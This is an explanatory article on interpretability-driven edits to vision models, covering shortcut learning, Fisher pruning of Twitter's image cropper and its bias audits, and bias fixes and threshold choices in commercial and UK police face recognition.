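# The track record of interpretability-driven edits to deployed vision models

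## What an interpretability-driven edit is and how to judge it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that looks inside a trained neural network to find what it relies on to produce an answer. In an interpretability-driven edit, someone uses that kind of inspection to choose what to change in a trained model. People usually make such edits when a model gets right answers for a bad reason. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. In a public collection of skin photographs, colourful band-aids appear mostly beside harmless moles, so a classifier trained on the collection learns to treat a band-aid as a sign that there is no cancer. An engineer can look for the band-aid signal inside the network and remove it. Whether the edited model then does better on photographs from another clinic has to be tested separately.

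### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, one for the strength of each colour at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A layer's outputs are called its activations. The embedding is a list of activations from late in the network, often several hundred or a few thousand long, that represents the whole image. A final layer, the head, turns the embedding into one score per possible label, and the classifier picks the label with the highest score.

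Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a model as a feature extractor followed by a head, and note that the split can fall at any layer. Many edits leave the extractor alone and change only what happens after it. Face recognition often stops at the extractor's output, the embedding. The system stores this embedding as a template, compares it with the embedding of a new photograph, and declares a match if the two are similar enough.

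Training sets the network's weights by running labelled images through it and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which image features the network should use, and using any feature that predicts the label will reduce the error.

### Why classifiers learn shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no causal link to it. As a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. At least three rules would have solved the training set: classify by shape, by position, or by the number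 of white pixels (the moons were smaller). No number of test images with the old layout could have distinguished a shape rule from a position rule.

The same thing happens with data that nobody rigged. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and a hospital's pneumonia rate helps predict whether a patient there has pneumonia. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models for predicting product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing that relied on production speed, although quality depended on the forces applied to the metal.

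Researchers only partly understand why a network relies on the token when the lungs are also in the picture. Delzer and Bender point to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to fit easy features such as a colour cast or a watermark before complicated ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites theoretical work that attributes the problem to the usual loss function, the formula that scores errors during training. That loss favours classifiers that separate the classes by the widest possible margin, and a shortcut can widen the margin even when it is less reliable than the real feature.

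Terminology varies. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) treats "spurious" and "shortcut" as near-synonyms, while medical papers tend to use "confounder". Some authors refer to "Clever Hans" models, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

### The tools

An attribution map is a heatmap of how much each part of an image contributed to the model's output. Some methods estimate how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others pass the score back layer by layer, so that the values assigned to the pixels add up to the score. These maps are good at exposing a watermark in a corner but much worse at exposing a tint that covers the whole image. They show where the evidence is but not what the network does with it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that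 different methods can give quite different maps for the same prediction, and that some barely respond to changes in the model's weights.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations instead of pixels. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to show what information can easily be read from each layer. If a probe can identify the hospital from an X-ray's embedding, the embedding contains that information. But the model may not use it, in which case deleting it will not change any diagnoses.

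Concept directions go a step further. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, collected images that show a concept, say stripes, along with random images, and trained a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two sets. The vector $v$ perpendicular to the boundary points towards "more striped". They then asked how the score $h$ for "zebra" changes as the activations $a$ move a little way along that vector:

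$$S = \nabla h(a) \cdot v$$

The share of zebra pictures with a positive $S$ measures how much the class depends on stripes. Any set of images, even a random one, yields some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times against fresh random images, and discarded concepts whose scores were not consistent. Pahde and colleagues add that vectors found this way can pick up distracting signals in the data and point somewhat off the concept. This error is a problem for measurement and a bigger one for anyone who plans to delete the direction.

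Ablation, the bluntest test, switches a component off and measures how much worse the model performs. The result depends on what value replaces the component's output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) distinguishes setting the component to zero from setting it to its average over the training data, and warns that zeroing gives noisy results because it can create disruptions that never occur naturally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) raises a similar problem with replacement values that contradict the rest of the signal. The network then processes the image in a way it never processed any training image, and part of the measured damage comes from this mismatch rather than from losing the component.

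Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, from which it can rebuild the original. Ideally, each nonzero entry stands for one recognisable feature. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained one with 24,576 features on CLIP, a family of public models that place images and text in one embedding space. One feature responded to views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. To test what a feature does, they change its entry in the list, rebuild the activations, add back whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and compare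 the model's output before and after. The names people give to features still deserve some suspicion. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) points out that the images that activate a feature most strongly show what correlates with it but do not isolate what it represents.

The tools for planning an edit fall into two rough classes. Maps and probes suggest where a shortcut might be. Ablating or otherwise changing a feature and watching the output gives evidence of whether the model depends on it. Concept directions can do either, depending on whether anyone intervenes along them.

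### Where an edit can act

*IMPACTX* (2025) cites a survey that lists four places where explanations can improve a model: the training data, the intermediate features, the loss function and the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights). Engineers maintaining a deployed system also have a few cruder options. The choices for the band-aid problem are listed below.

| Place | What the engineer does about the band-aids |
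|---|---|
| Training data | Removes the affected photographs, or adds malignant moles with band-aids, and retrains |
| Loss function | Adds a penalty whenever the output is sensitive to the band-aid, and trains further |
| Weights | Prunes the channels that respond to band-aids, or refits only the head |
| Activations at run time | Subtracts the band-aid direction from the activations of every incoming image |
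| Decision threshold | Sends a patient for examination at a lower cancer score |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model out of use |

Retraining on better data is the most thorough option, but Pahde and colleagues note that it needs the full training set and can be too costly to repeat every time a fault turns up. Changing activations at run time needs no training at all. If $v$ has length one, the simplest version replaces the activations $a$ with

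$$a' = a - (v \cdot a)\,v$$

which leaves nothing along the band-aid direction for later layers to use. The operation applies to all images, including those without a band-aid, and if some real sign of cancer lies partly along the same direction, part of that sign goes too. Pahde and colleagues call this "collateral damage". The risk is not far-fetched in their field, where a network's representation of suspicious colour patterns may be tangled up with its representation of ordinary variation in skin tone.

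Changing a model's output threshold or withdrawing the model from use doesn't alter the network's internals. Both are quick, and people who analyze a model carefully sometimes conclude that no more targeted change will be enough.

### Production, public and research models

It matters greatly whose model was edited. A production system is in live use, such as a police force's face matcher or a website's cropping tool. A public model, such as CLIP, is one that its makers have released and others build into products. A research model exists only for an experiment, although it often starts from public weights. Pahde and colleagues, for example, took standard image networks trained on ImageNet, a large public photo collection, and trained them further on medical images.

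Companies seldom publish repairs to production systems. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly served the organisations' own engineers, who used them to audit models before deployment. Faults fixed at that stage leave no public trace. The public record therefore relies heavily on public and research models, which biases it in two ways. Researchers often plant the shortcut themselves, so they know what to look for, while an engineer with a live system usually does not. But they also publish failures that a company would have little reason to announce.

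### Four tests of whether an edit held up

An edit has held up if its intended improvement remains when the data or the model changes. Four tests help assess this, and passing one is only weak evidence that an edit will pass the others.

The easiest test of an edit is accuracy on same-distribution data, meaning new images drawn from the same pool as the training set. This test measures how much accuracy the model lost in the edit, but it cannot show whether the model has stopped using the shortcut, because the shortcut still helps predict the label on those images.

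Accuracy on the subgroups where the shortcut is absent or misleading is a better test of an edit. Delzer and Bender group images by label and by whether the shortcut is present, which gives four groups for a two-label task. They report both the average accuracy over the groups and the accuracy in the worst one. Worst-group accuracy is the standard measure in this literature. However, these measures require knowing which images contain the shortcut, and the groups that matter most are usually tiny.

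Data from a new source, such as another hospital, camera or country, is a harder test because many properties of the images change at once. A model that no longer uses the metal token may still use the contrast of a scan to identify the hospital. Worst-group accuracy on the old data could be high despite this, because the groups cover only the shortcut that someone had already thought of.

The remaining test is whether the edit survives an adversary who looks for inputs that bring the old behaviour back, or later fine-tuning, the further training that most public models undergo once others adopt them. Delzer and Bender explain how harmless-looking training can undo a subtraction like the one above. If the layers before the subtraction keep learning, they may come to represent the shortcut along a new direction, which the subtraction misses. More generally, Barez and colleagues argue that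 an evaluation covers a model only as it was when tested, and that its guarantees weaken as the weights change.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and the shortcut appears in 950 of them. The model gets 98% of those 950 right but only 40% of the other 50. After an engineer edits the model, it gets 94% of the first group and 80% of the second right.

| | With shortcut (950 images) | Without shortcut (50 images) | Average on this test set | Average if half the images lack the shortcut |
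|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 98% (931 correct) | 40% (20 correct) | 95.1% | 69% |
| After the edit | 94% (893 correct) | 80% (40 correct) | 93.3% | 87% |

On the old test set, the edit loses 38 correct answers and gains 20, so average accuracy falls by 1.8 points. If the model is then used where half the images lack the shortcut, the same edit raises accuracy by 18 points. Anyone who had judged the edit by its average accuracy on the old data would have rejected it.

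The average accuracy applies only to one particular mix of images. If $s$ is the share of images without the shortcut, accuracy in per cent is $98 - 58s$ before the edit and $94 - 14s$ after it, and the two are equal at $s = 1/11$, or about 9%. Counting all errors alike, the edit does net harm below that share and net good above it. The share in the test set was 5%, so the edit lowered average accuracy there. Such losses are common, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* reports that existing remedies often lower accuracy on same-distribution data.

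The gap can be wider in practice than in the invented example. Delzer and Bender trained a research model to spot breast-cancer metastases in 800 tissue images from Camelyon17, a public dataset. They picked the images so that 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from another, whose slides have a different colour cast. The model scored 99.0% on 200 held-out images with the same mix. On 6,800 test images divided evenly among the four combinations of hospital and label, it scored 55.3%, only slightly better than guessing, and in the worst group it scored 9.2%. Its two errors on the held-out images were a hint of the problem, because they were the only images in one of the groups where the colour pointed to the wrong label.

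## Twitter's image cropper, 2018 to 2021

From 2018 to 2021, Twitter (now X) used a neural network to crop photographs in users' timelines. The site received millions of images a day, and Twitter staff published both the cropper's design and a study of its faults. Before launch, Twitter's engineers measured how much each part of the network mattered, then deleted large parts of it. In 2021 the company stopped using the cropper for most photographs, based on a different kind of evidence.

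### How the cropper worked

Twitter's timeline shows pictures in a few fixed shapes, so many have to be cropped. Twitter first used a face detector to decide where to crop. When it launched the replacement, Twitter said the detector often missed faces and sometimes found them where there were none.

The new network predicted saliency, which is how likely a person is to look at each part of an image. Researchers measure saliency with eye trackers and have found that people look mostly at faces, text, animals and areas of high contrast. Twitter's saliency map was the network's prediction of where people would look, whereas in interpretability research the term often means an attribution map, which is used to explain a model's output.

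*Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study from inside the company, describes the procedure. The network scores every point on a grid laid over the picture. The software finds the highest-scoring point and trims either the width or the height so that this point stays in the frame. If the scores in the left and right halves are nearly mirror images, it crops around the centre instead. Otherwise the crop depends only on the position of the highest score, even if another point scores almost as high.

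### Pruning the network for speed

The best gaze predictors of the time were too slow to process every upload. *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning*, by Theis, Korshunova and colleagues at Twitter (2018), describes two ways they made a predictor called DeepGaze II faster. One was distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The small network learned mostly from gaze maps that were averaged across ten DeepGaze II models for a large set of images, and partly from real eye-tracking data.

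The other was Fisher pruning, which removes whole feature maps. A feature map is a grid of activations that records where in an image some learned pattern occurs. To find out exactly how much the network needs each one, an engineer would have to ablate them one at a time, and one of Twitter's two designs had 7,219. Fisher pruning estimates the damage instead. Imagine a switch on feature map $k$, currently at 1. For each of $N$ training images, compute $g_{nk}$, the rate at which the error on image $n$ changes as the switch starts to move. The estimated rise in average error from turning the switch to 0 is

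$$\Delta_k = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} g_{nk}^2$$

The formula treats the error as a parabola with the trained network at the bottom, where the slope is zero and only the curvature matters. The average squared gradient approximates this curvature. It is also an estimate of a statistical quantity called Fisher information, which gives the method its name. Training already computes the necessary gradients, so the estimate takes little extra computation.

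Theis and colleagues then set the damage against the computation saved. If removing map $k$ changes the computing cost by $\Delta C_k$, a negative number, they removed the map with the lowest value of

$$\Delta_k + \beta\,\Delta C_k$$

where $\beta$ fixes how much accuracy to give up for speed. They trained for ten more steps, estimated everything again, removed the next map, and so on. One network lost 2,250 of its 2,803 feature maps this way. On a public benchmark it scored 85% on a standard measure of how well a gaze map separates the points people looked at from other points. DeepGaze II scored 88%, with more than twenty times as much computation.

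Twitter used this method to build the deployed cropper. In its launch announcement, the company described distillation and pruning, referred readers to the paper for details, and said that the system was rolling out on the web, iOS and Android. Yee and colleagues confirm that the production model used both techniques. That model may not have been one of the published networks, because Yee and colleagues list the CAT2000 dataset among its training data, while Theis and colleagues used CAT2000 only for testing.

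The pruning score measures only the average error in predicting gaze. Theis and colleagues checked by eye that even a heavily pruned network still responded to faces, people and text, but they did not break down its scores by who was in the picture. A feature map that mattered only for a small share of photographs, such as those of dark faces in poor light, would have a low $\Delta_k$ and be an early candidate for deletion. Whether this happened is unknown, because Yee and colleagues tested the cropper's model for bias but not the unpruned model it came from.

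### The complaints

Twitter had tested the cropper for bias before launch. Its staff put two faces into one image, noted which face had the higher score, and repeated this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white faces with Black, Indian and Asian ones, and men with women. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that these tests showed no racial or gender bias. But a test with 200 trials would detect a true split of 54 to 46 only about one time in five at the usual 95% confidence level.

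Users noticed the problem first. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023) report in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* that on 18 September 2020, a PhD student named Colin Madland posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague. The preview showed only Madland, who is white, even after he flipped the image. Another user put photos of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on.

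*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes how users then tested rival explanations. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie was the cause, another user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell. PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020) reported that inverting the colours did change the result. Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier complaint, from January 2019, that had attracted little attention. The preview of a news photograph of two men and two women had shown the men's heads but cut off the women's.

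### What Twitter's own study found

Yee and colleagues collected photographs of celebrities from the public database Wikidata and sorted them into four groups: 621 Black women, 1,348 Black men, 213 white women and 606 white men. They drew one picture at random from each of two groups, joined them side by side, ran the model and recorded which picture contained the highest score. They repeated this 10,000 times for each of the six possible pairings, giving a margin of error of about one percentage point.

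According to the figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the cropper favored women in 58% of comparisons with men, and white people in 54% of comparisons with Black people. An unbiased cropper would favor each group half the time.

An outside audit, *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found much larger gaps. It used studio portraits with uniform lighting and neutral expressions, arranged in tall strips the same shape as the Obama and McConnell picture, 500 for each pairing.

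| Pairing | Share won by the first group, Yee and colleagues | Share won by the first group, Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White women and Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men and Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women and Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

Each column shows the cropper's bias only under particular test conditions. Prabhu and colleagues warn that a small change to the lighting, the background or the shape of the strip could radically alter the results. An informal experiment by a Twitter user, on a plain white background, had found a preference for Black faces. When Yee and colleagues scored each celebrity photograph separately and then compared the top scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men became one for Black men. The faces and the network were the same, so the racial disparity depended partly on what else was in the picture.

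Yee and colleagues' best guess is that contrast explains the cropper's preferences, though they call their explanation speculative. Most of the celebrity photographs have dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out, and dark eyes stand out more in a light face. Make-up may add contrast to women's faces. The highest score in a picture also tended to be higher for women than for men, although the median score did not. The researchers did not test whether the eye-tracking data already contained the same preferences.

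Twitter's researchers ran a smaller test of the complaint about women's bodies, which they discussed under the film-theory term "male gaze". They took 100 tall photographs of each sex in which the gaze map had more than one peak. At most three crops in each hundred missed the head, and those centred on things like the number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues tested the kind of picture users had complained about, full-length photographs of women at award ceremonies in front of walls covered in logos. Of 336 crops, 138 (41%) showed the body in the way users had objected to. The two results are compatible, because text pulled the crop away from the face in both and the red-carpet pictures had far more text at body height. Apple's attention-based model produced face-centred crops for all 336 pictures, so the problem was not inherent in predicting gaze.

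### Argmax bias

Yee and colleagues argue that taking only the highest score, an operation called argmax, turns small differences in score into large differences in who gets seen. They named this effect argmax bias.

Suppose a photograph shows two people, and the first face scores 0.51 and the second 0.50. Argmax always picks the face with the higher score, however small the lead, so in 1,000 pictures with these scores it would pick the first face every time. If the software instead picked a face at random in proportion to the scores, it would pick the first about 505 times.

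Real scores vary, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. If each face's score follows a bell curve around those same averages, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the first face scores higher about 64% of the time, even though the average scores differ by only 2%.

Sharing worsens the effect of argmax because everyone who uploads the same picture gets the same crop, and a few pictures reach very large audiences who never see the alternative. Yee and colleagues show a group picture of AI researchers from a January 2019 article, apparently the picture behind the early complaint. Its top and bottom halves score almost equally, and cropping around the second-highest point would have moved the preview from the bottom half to the top. Yee and colleagues left a precise measurement of the effect to later work. Because argmax amplifies a consistent difference that already exists in the scores,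 replacing it would have left the underlying preference in the network.

### Why Twitter removed the cropper

Yee and colleagues considered several repairs. Choosing the focal point at random, in proportion to the scores, would mean that the slightly higher of two close scores didn't always set the crop, but the same photograph could then be cropped differently each time. Averaging the best points might centre the crop on the empty space between two faces. Users could choose among a few high-scoring points or pick any point they liked, but this would take some effort. Showing the whole picture would need no model, but very long images would shrink until they were hard to read.

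They compared these options only on paper and did not try retraining or editing the network, so the study provides no evidence that a repair would have failed. They argue for removal because even a cropper with perfectly equal rates would do harm. Cutting the darker-skinned person out of a picture of two software engineers means something different from doing so in a picture of two criminals, and the network has no access to that context. A viewer who sees a woman's body without her head does not know that a jersey number caused the crop. In their view, the mistake was to assume that every picture has a best crop that software can predict. A more practical reason for removal is that the measurements were unstable, so a repair tuned to equal rates on celebrity photographs might well have produced unequal rates on a white background.

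In March 2021 Twitter began testing an interface that showed photographs of standard shapes in full, with an accurate preview before posting, and in May it launched this for everyone on iOS and Android. Its announcement concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people". *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) describes the algorithm as "partially decommissioned". This fits the announcement better than Li and colleagues' description of it as gone altogether, because the change covered only standard shapes in the two phone apps. Distribution shift cannot affect how those photographs are cropped, because a model no longer crops them.

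That August, Twitter offered $7,000 in prizes to outsiders who could find further harms in the cropper. Entrants had a week, with access to the model and its code. The winner, graduate student Bogdan Kulynych, generated artificial faces, altered their features slightly and watched how the cropper responded. Sims reports in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds* that it favoured faces that were slimmer, younger, lighter and more stereotypically feminine. Collier (2021) reports in *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* that other entrants found it tended to pass over people with white or grey hair, headscarves or wheelchairs. Yee and colleagues had not tested for any of these, and a repair that equalised race and gender could have left them all in place.

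### How far this was interpretability

Fisher pruning is an interpretability-driven edit only in a weak sense. Engineers chose what to delete by measuring the network's internals, without examining what any feature map represented.

The 2021 study is a borderline case because Yee and colleagues varied the inputs and read the gaze map, an intermediate step between photograph and crop, but did not examine neurons or layers. The map showed that numbers and badges were causing the stray crops, and it revealed the near-ties that lead to argmax bias. Neither is visible in a finished crop. The map could not explain the racial disparity. To test the contrast theory, someone could have changed the contrast of otherwise identical pictures, or switched off the feature maps that respond to contrast and run the pairs again. Twitter could withdraw the cropper without knowing what caused the disparity,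 but an engineer would have needed to know that before editing the network.

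## Bias fixes in commercial and police face recognition

Outside testers measured the outputs of the production systems in this section and found bias in all of them. The vendors and the police responded by retraining models, setting a stricter threshold and replacing an algorithm. As far as is publicly known, nobody chose any of these fixes by examining a network's internals. The fixes are a useful comparison for interpretability-driven edits because they show how much a repair can achieve when nobody knows why the model fails.

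### Gender Shades and the vendors' new releases

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, that labelled photographed faces as male or female. The researchers built a test set from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries, because existing collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people. They labelled each face by gender and by skin type, using a six-point scale from dermatology for skin type, and counted errors separately for darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

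All three services had overall error rates between 6% and 12% but did far worse on darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018, after each vendor had released a new version, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Service | Darker women, first audit | Darker women, follow-up | Lighter men, first audit | Lighter men, follow-up |
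|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The follow-up added two companies that the first audit had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 23%, so publicity may well have prompted the three companies named in the first audit to improve. But there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos to show how much they improved over the same period.

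Information about the repairs comes mainly from company announcements. Microsoft said it had expanded its training and test data, collected new data with attention to skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. IBM described broader training data and a more capable model. These repairs changed the training data and the whole set of weights and did not target a particular component.

The improvement is large, but the follow-up was a weak test of whether it would last. It used the same portraits as the first audit, all of politicians facing a camera in decent light. IBM's own re-test had put its new error rate for darker-skinned women at about 3.5%, a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured, so the measured gain depended heavily on the test method. Labelling gender is also a different task from recognising a person, and success at one is weak evidence about the other. Microsoft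 announced in 2022 that it would retire gender labelling from its face service.

### What NIST's tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-matching algorithms that vendors submit. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. The rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. The rate of missed matches differed much less. *Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article by the face-comparison software vendor CaraComp, still gives the same range for false positives. Most algorithms had a raised false-positive rate on East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not. This suggests that training data may be a cause, although Grother and colleagues did not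 test that explanation.

Large gaps remain even in the best systems. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the most accurate system in March 2025 wrongly matched West African women over 65 at 358 times the rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. NIST uses groups like these in its continuing tests. The ratio compares two extremes, and error rates could be low for both, so it is little help in estimating how many people a given police force would wrongly flag. That requires a test of a particular system at a particular setting, and the UK has published one.

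### How a one-to-many search works

British police search for unknown people among about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test. An officer submits a picture, called the probe, which might come from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software scores the probe's similarity to each stored photograph and returns the highest-scoring candidates. This is a one-to-many search, unlike the one-to-one comparison a phone makes to check that its owner is holding it.

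The threshold is the lowest score at which the software will return a candidate. With no threshold, every search returns somebody, even when the person being searched for has never been arrested. Raising the threshold removes wrong candidates, but if it is set high enough, it also removes correct ones.

Testers therefore measure two rates. The true positive identification rate is the share of searches that return the right person when that person is in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) covers the other case:

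$$\text{FPIR} = \frac{\text{searches for an absent person that return a candidate}}{\text{all searches for an absent person}}$$

The FPIR depends on the size of the database as well as on the threshold. If each comparison with a stranger had the same independent chance $p$ of scoring above the threshold, then a search of $N$ photographs would have

$$\text{FPIR} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Under that simplification, doubling the size of a database would raise an FPIR of 2.7% to about 5.3%. At the same threshold, the rate measured on a small test database will usually be lower than the rate on a large one.

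### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to test the database's algorithm, Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the design. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers. Most came from acting and extras agencies, and the rest were police cadets under 18. It mixed these photographs with roughly 180,000 real custody photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men). It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for volunteers whose picture was not.

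With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. Differences appeared once a threshold was applied. The National Physical Laboratory analysed false positives in detail at a threshold of 0.8, which was low enough for some to occur.

| Group | FPIR at 0.7 | FPIR at 0.8 | FPIR at 0.85 | FPIR at 0.9 | Right person found at 0.9 |
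|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11.6% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| Asian | 43.7% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 97.9% |
| Black | 51.0% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 86.9% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.0% |

At 0.8, a search for an absent Black person was over a hundred times as likely to return a match as a search for an absent white person. The difference is statistically significant, but the ratio is imprecise. The standard error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as expected if every false positive among the white volunteers came from a single person. One more or one fewer person with false positives would change the ratio greatly.

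The ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is also a poor guide to which threshold does the most harm. At 0.7, the Black rate is only about four times the white rate, but the gap is 39 percentage points, compared with 5.5 points at 0.8. Police could lower the threshold and truthfully report a smaller ratio, even though the system would return many more wrong candidates.

The disparity persists at a threshold of 0.9. False matches fall to zero for everyone, but the software now misses 13% of the Black volunteers who are in the database and only 2% of the Asian ones. Raising the threshold thus replaces unequal false matches with unequal missed matches. That may be a good trade, since a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion.

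A false match puts an innocent person at risk when their photo is already in the database. The National Physical Laboratory therefore also examined who would appear as a wrong top candidate, and found that the mix of people police search for can matter more than the algorithm's bias. At a threshold of 0.7, with equal numbers of probes from each group, Black women made up 37% of the wrong top candidates and white men 4%. When the probes were in proportion to arrests, the shares were 9% and 29%. In the laboratory's arrest figures, Black women accounted for about 1% of arrests in these groups and white men for 69%, so Black women's share of wrong top candidates was still about nine times their share of arrests.

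Image quality and database size are important differences between the test and real searches. The volunteers' pictures were sharp and large, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while many CCTV stills are smaller or less clear. The real database is also around a hundred times larger. The National Physical Laboratory notes that image quality changes the scores and that police may need to adjust the threshold to account for it.

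### A higher threshold, for about a month

The Home Office knew of the problem well before the public did. *Police* (Jones, 2026), a written answer to Parliament by the policing minister, dates the laboratory's first findings to March 2024. Police chiefs learned of them that September, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey), an investigation based on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold but reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

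The change had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. According to the council's documents, it greatly reduced the bias by race, age and gender but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Police reversed it because of that impact.

Whether the forces' complaint was justified depends on how many of the lost matches were correct, which nobody has published. The figures are consistent with either a small loss or a large one. If 15% of searches were for somebody in the database, and the higher threshold kept nearly all of those matches, the forces lost very little. The other searches that stopped returning anyone, about 41 in every 100, had been producing only wrong people. If 55% of searches were for somebody in the database, the new threshold discarded about three-quarters of the correct matches.

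The results on the laboratory's photographs support the first account, because raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only 7 in 100 correct matches. But a blurred still can score low even against the right person, so the second account could be more accurate. Police could have checked by re-running old searches in which other evidence had since identified the suspect.

The forces were also under pressure to search more. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that the police inspectorate told them to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing a case. Nothing outside policing prevented a change to the threshold. According to the Home Office's *Police*, another written answer, one chief constable sets it for all forces, weighing fairness against the need to find true matches, and the Home Office issues no guidance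 on thresholds. The data-protection regulator could not object because it did not know about the bias. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said that the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

Wilding and Boffey could not get the Home Office or the council to disclose the current threshold. However, the Home Office summary gives a true positive rate of over 99% at the setting police use. In the laboratory's results, the rate is 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.8, so police probably use a threshold of around 0.8 or lower, where the disparities in false positives are substantial.

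Officials defend the searches by saying that a trained operator compares the faces, then an investigating officer reviews the match and looks for other evidence. The laboratory did not test how well those checks work. According to Wilding and Boffey, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a false match.

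The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. The pause resembles Twitter's decision to stop using its image cropper.

### The replacement algorithm

For the national database, the Home Office bought a different algorithm, from the French company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, across a range of thresholds in the laboratory's tests, the new algorithm found the right person in 100% of searches and had an FPIR of 0% for every group. If these results held in use, police would no longer have to choose between getting leads and treating groups fairly, and would have no operational reason to undo the fix.

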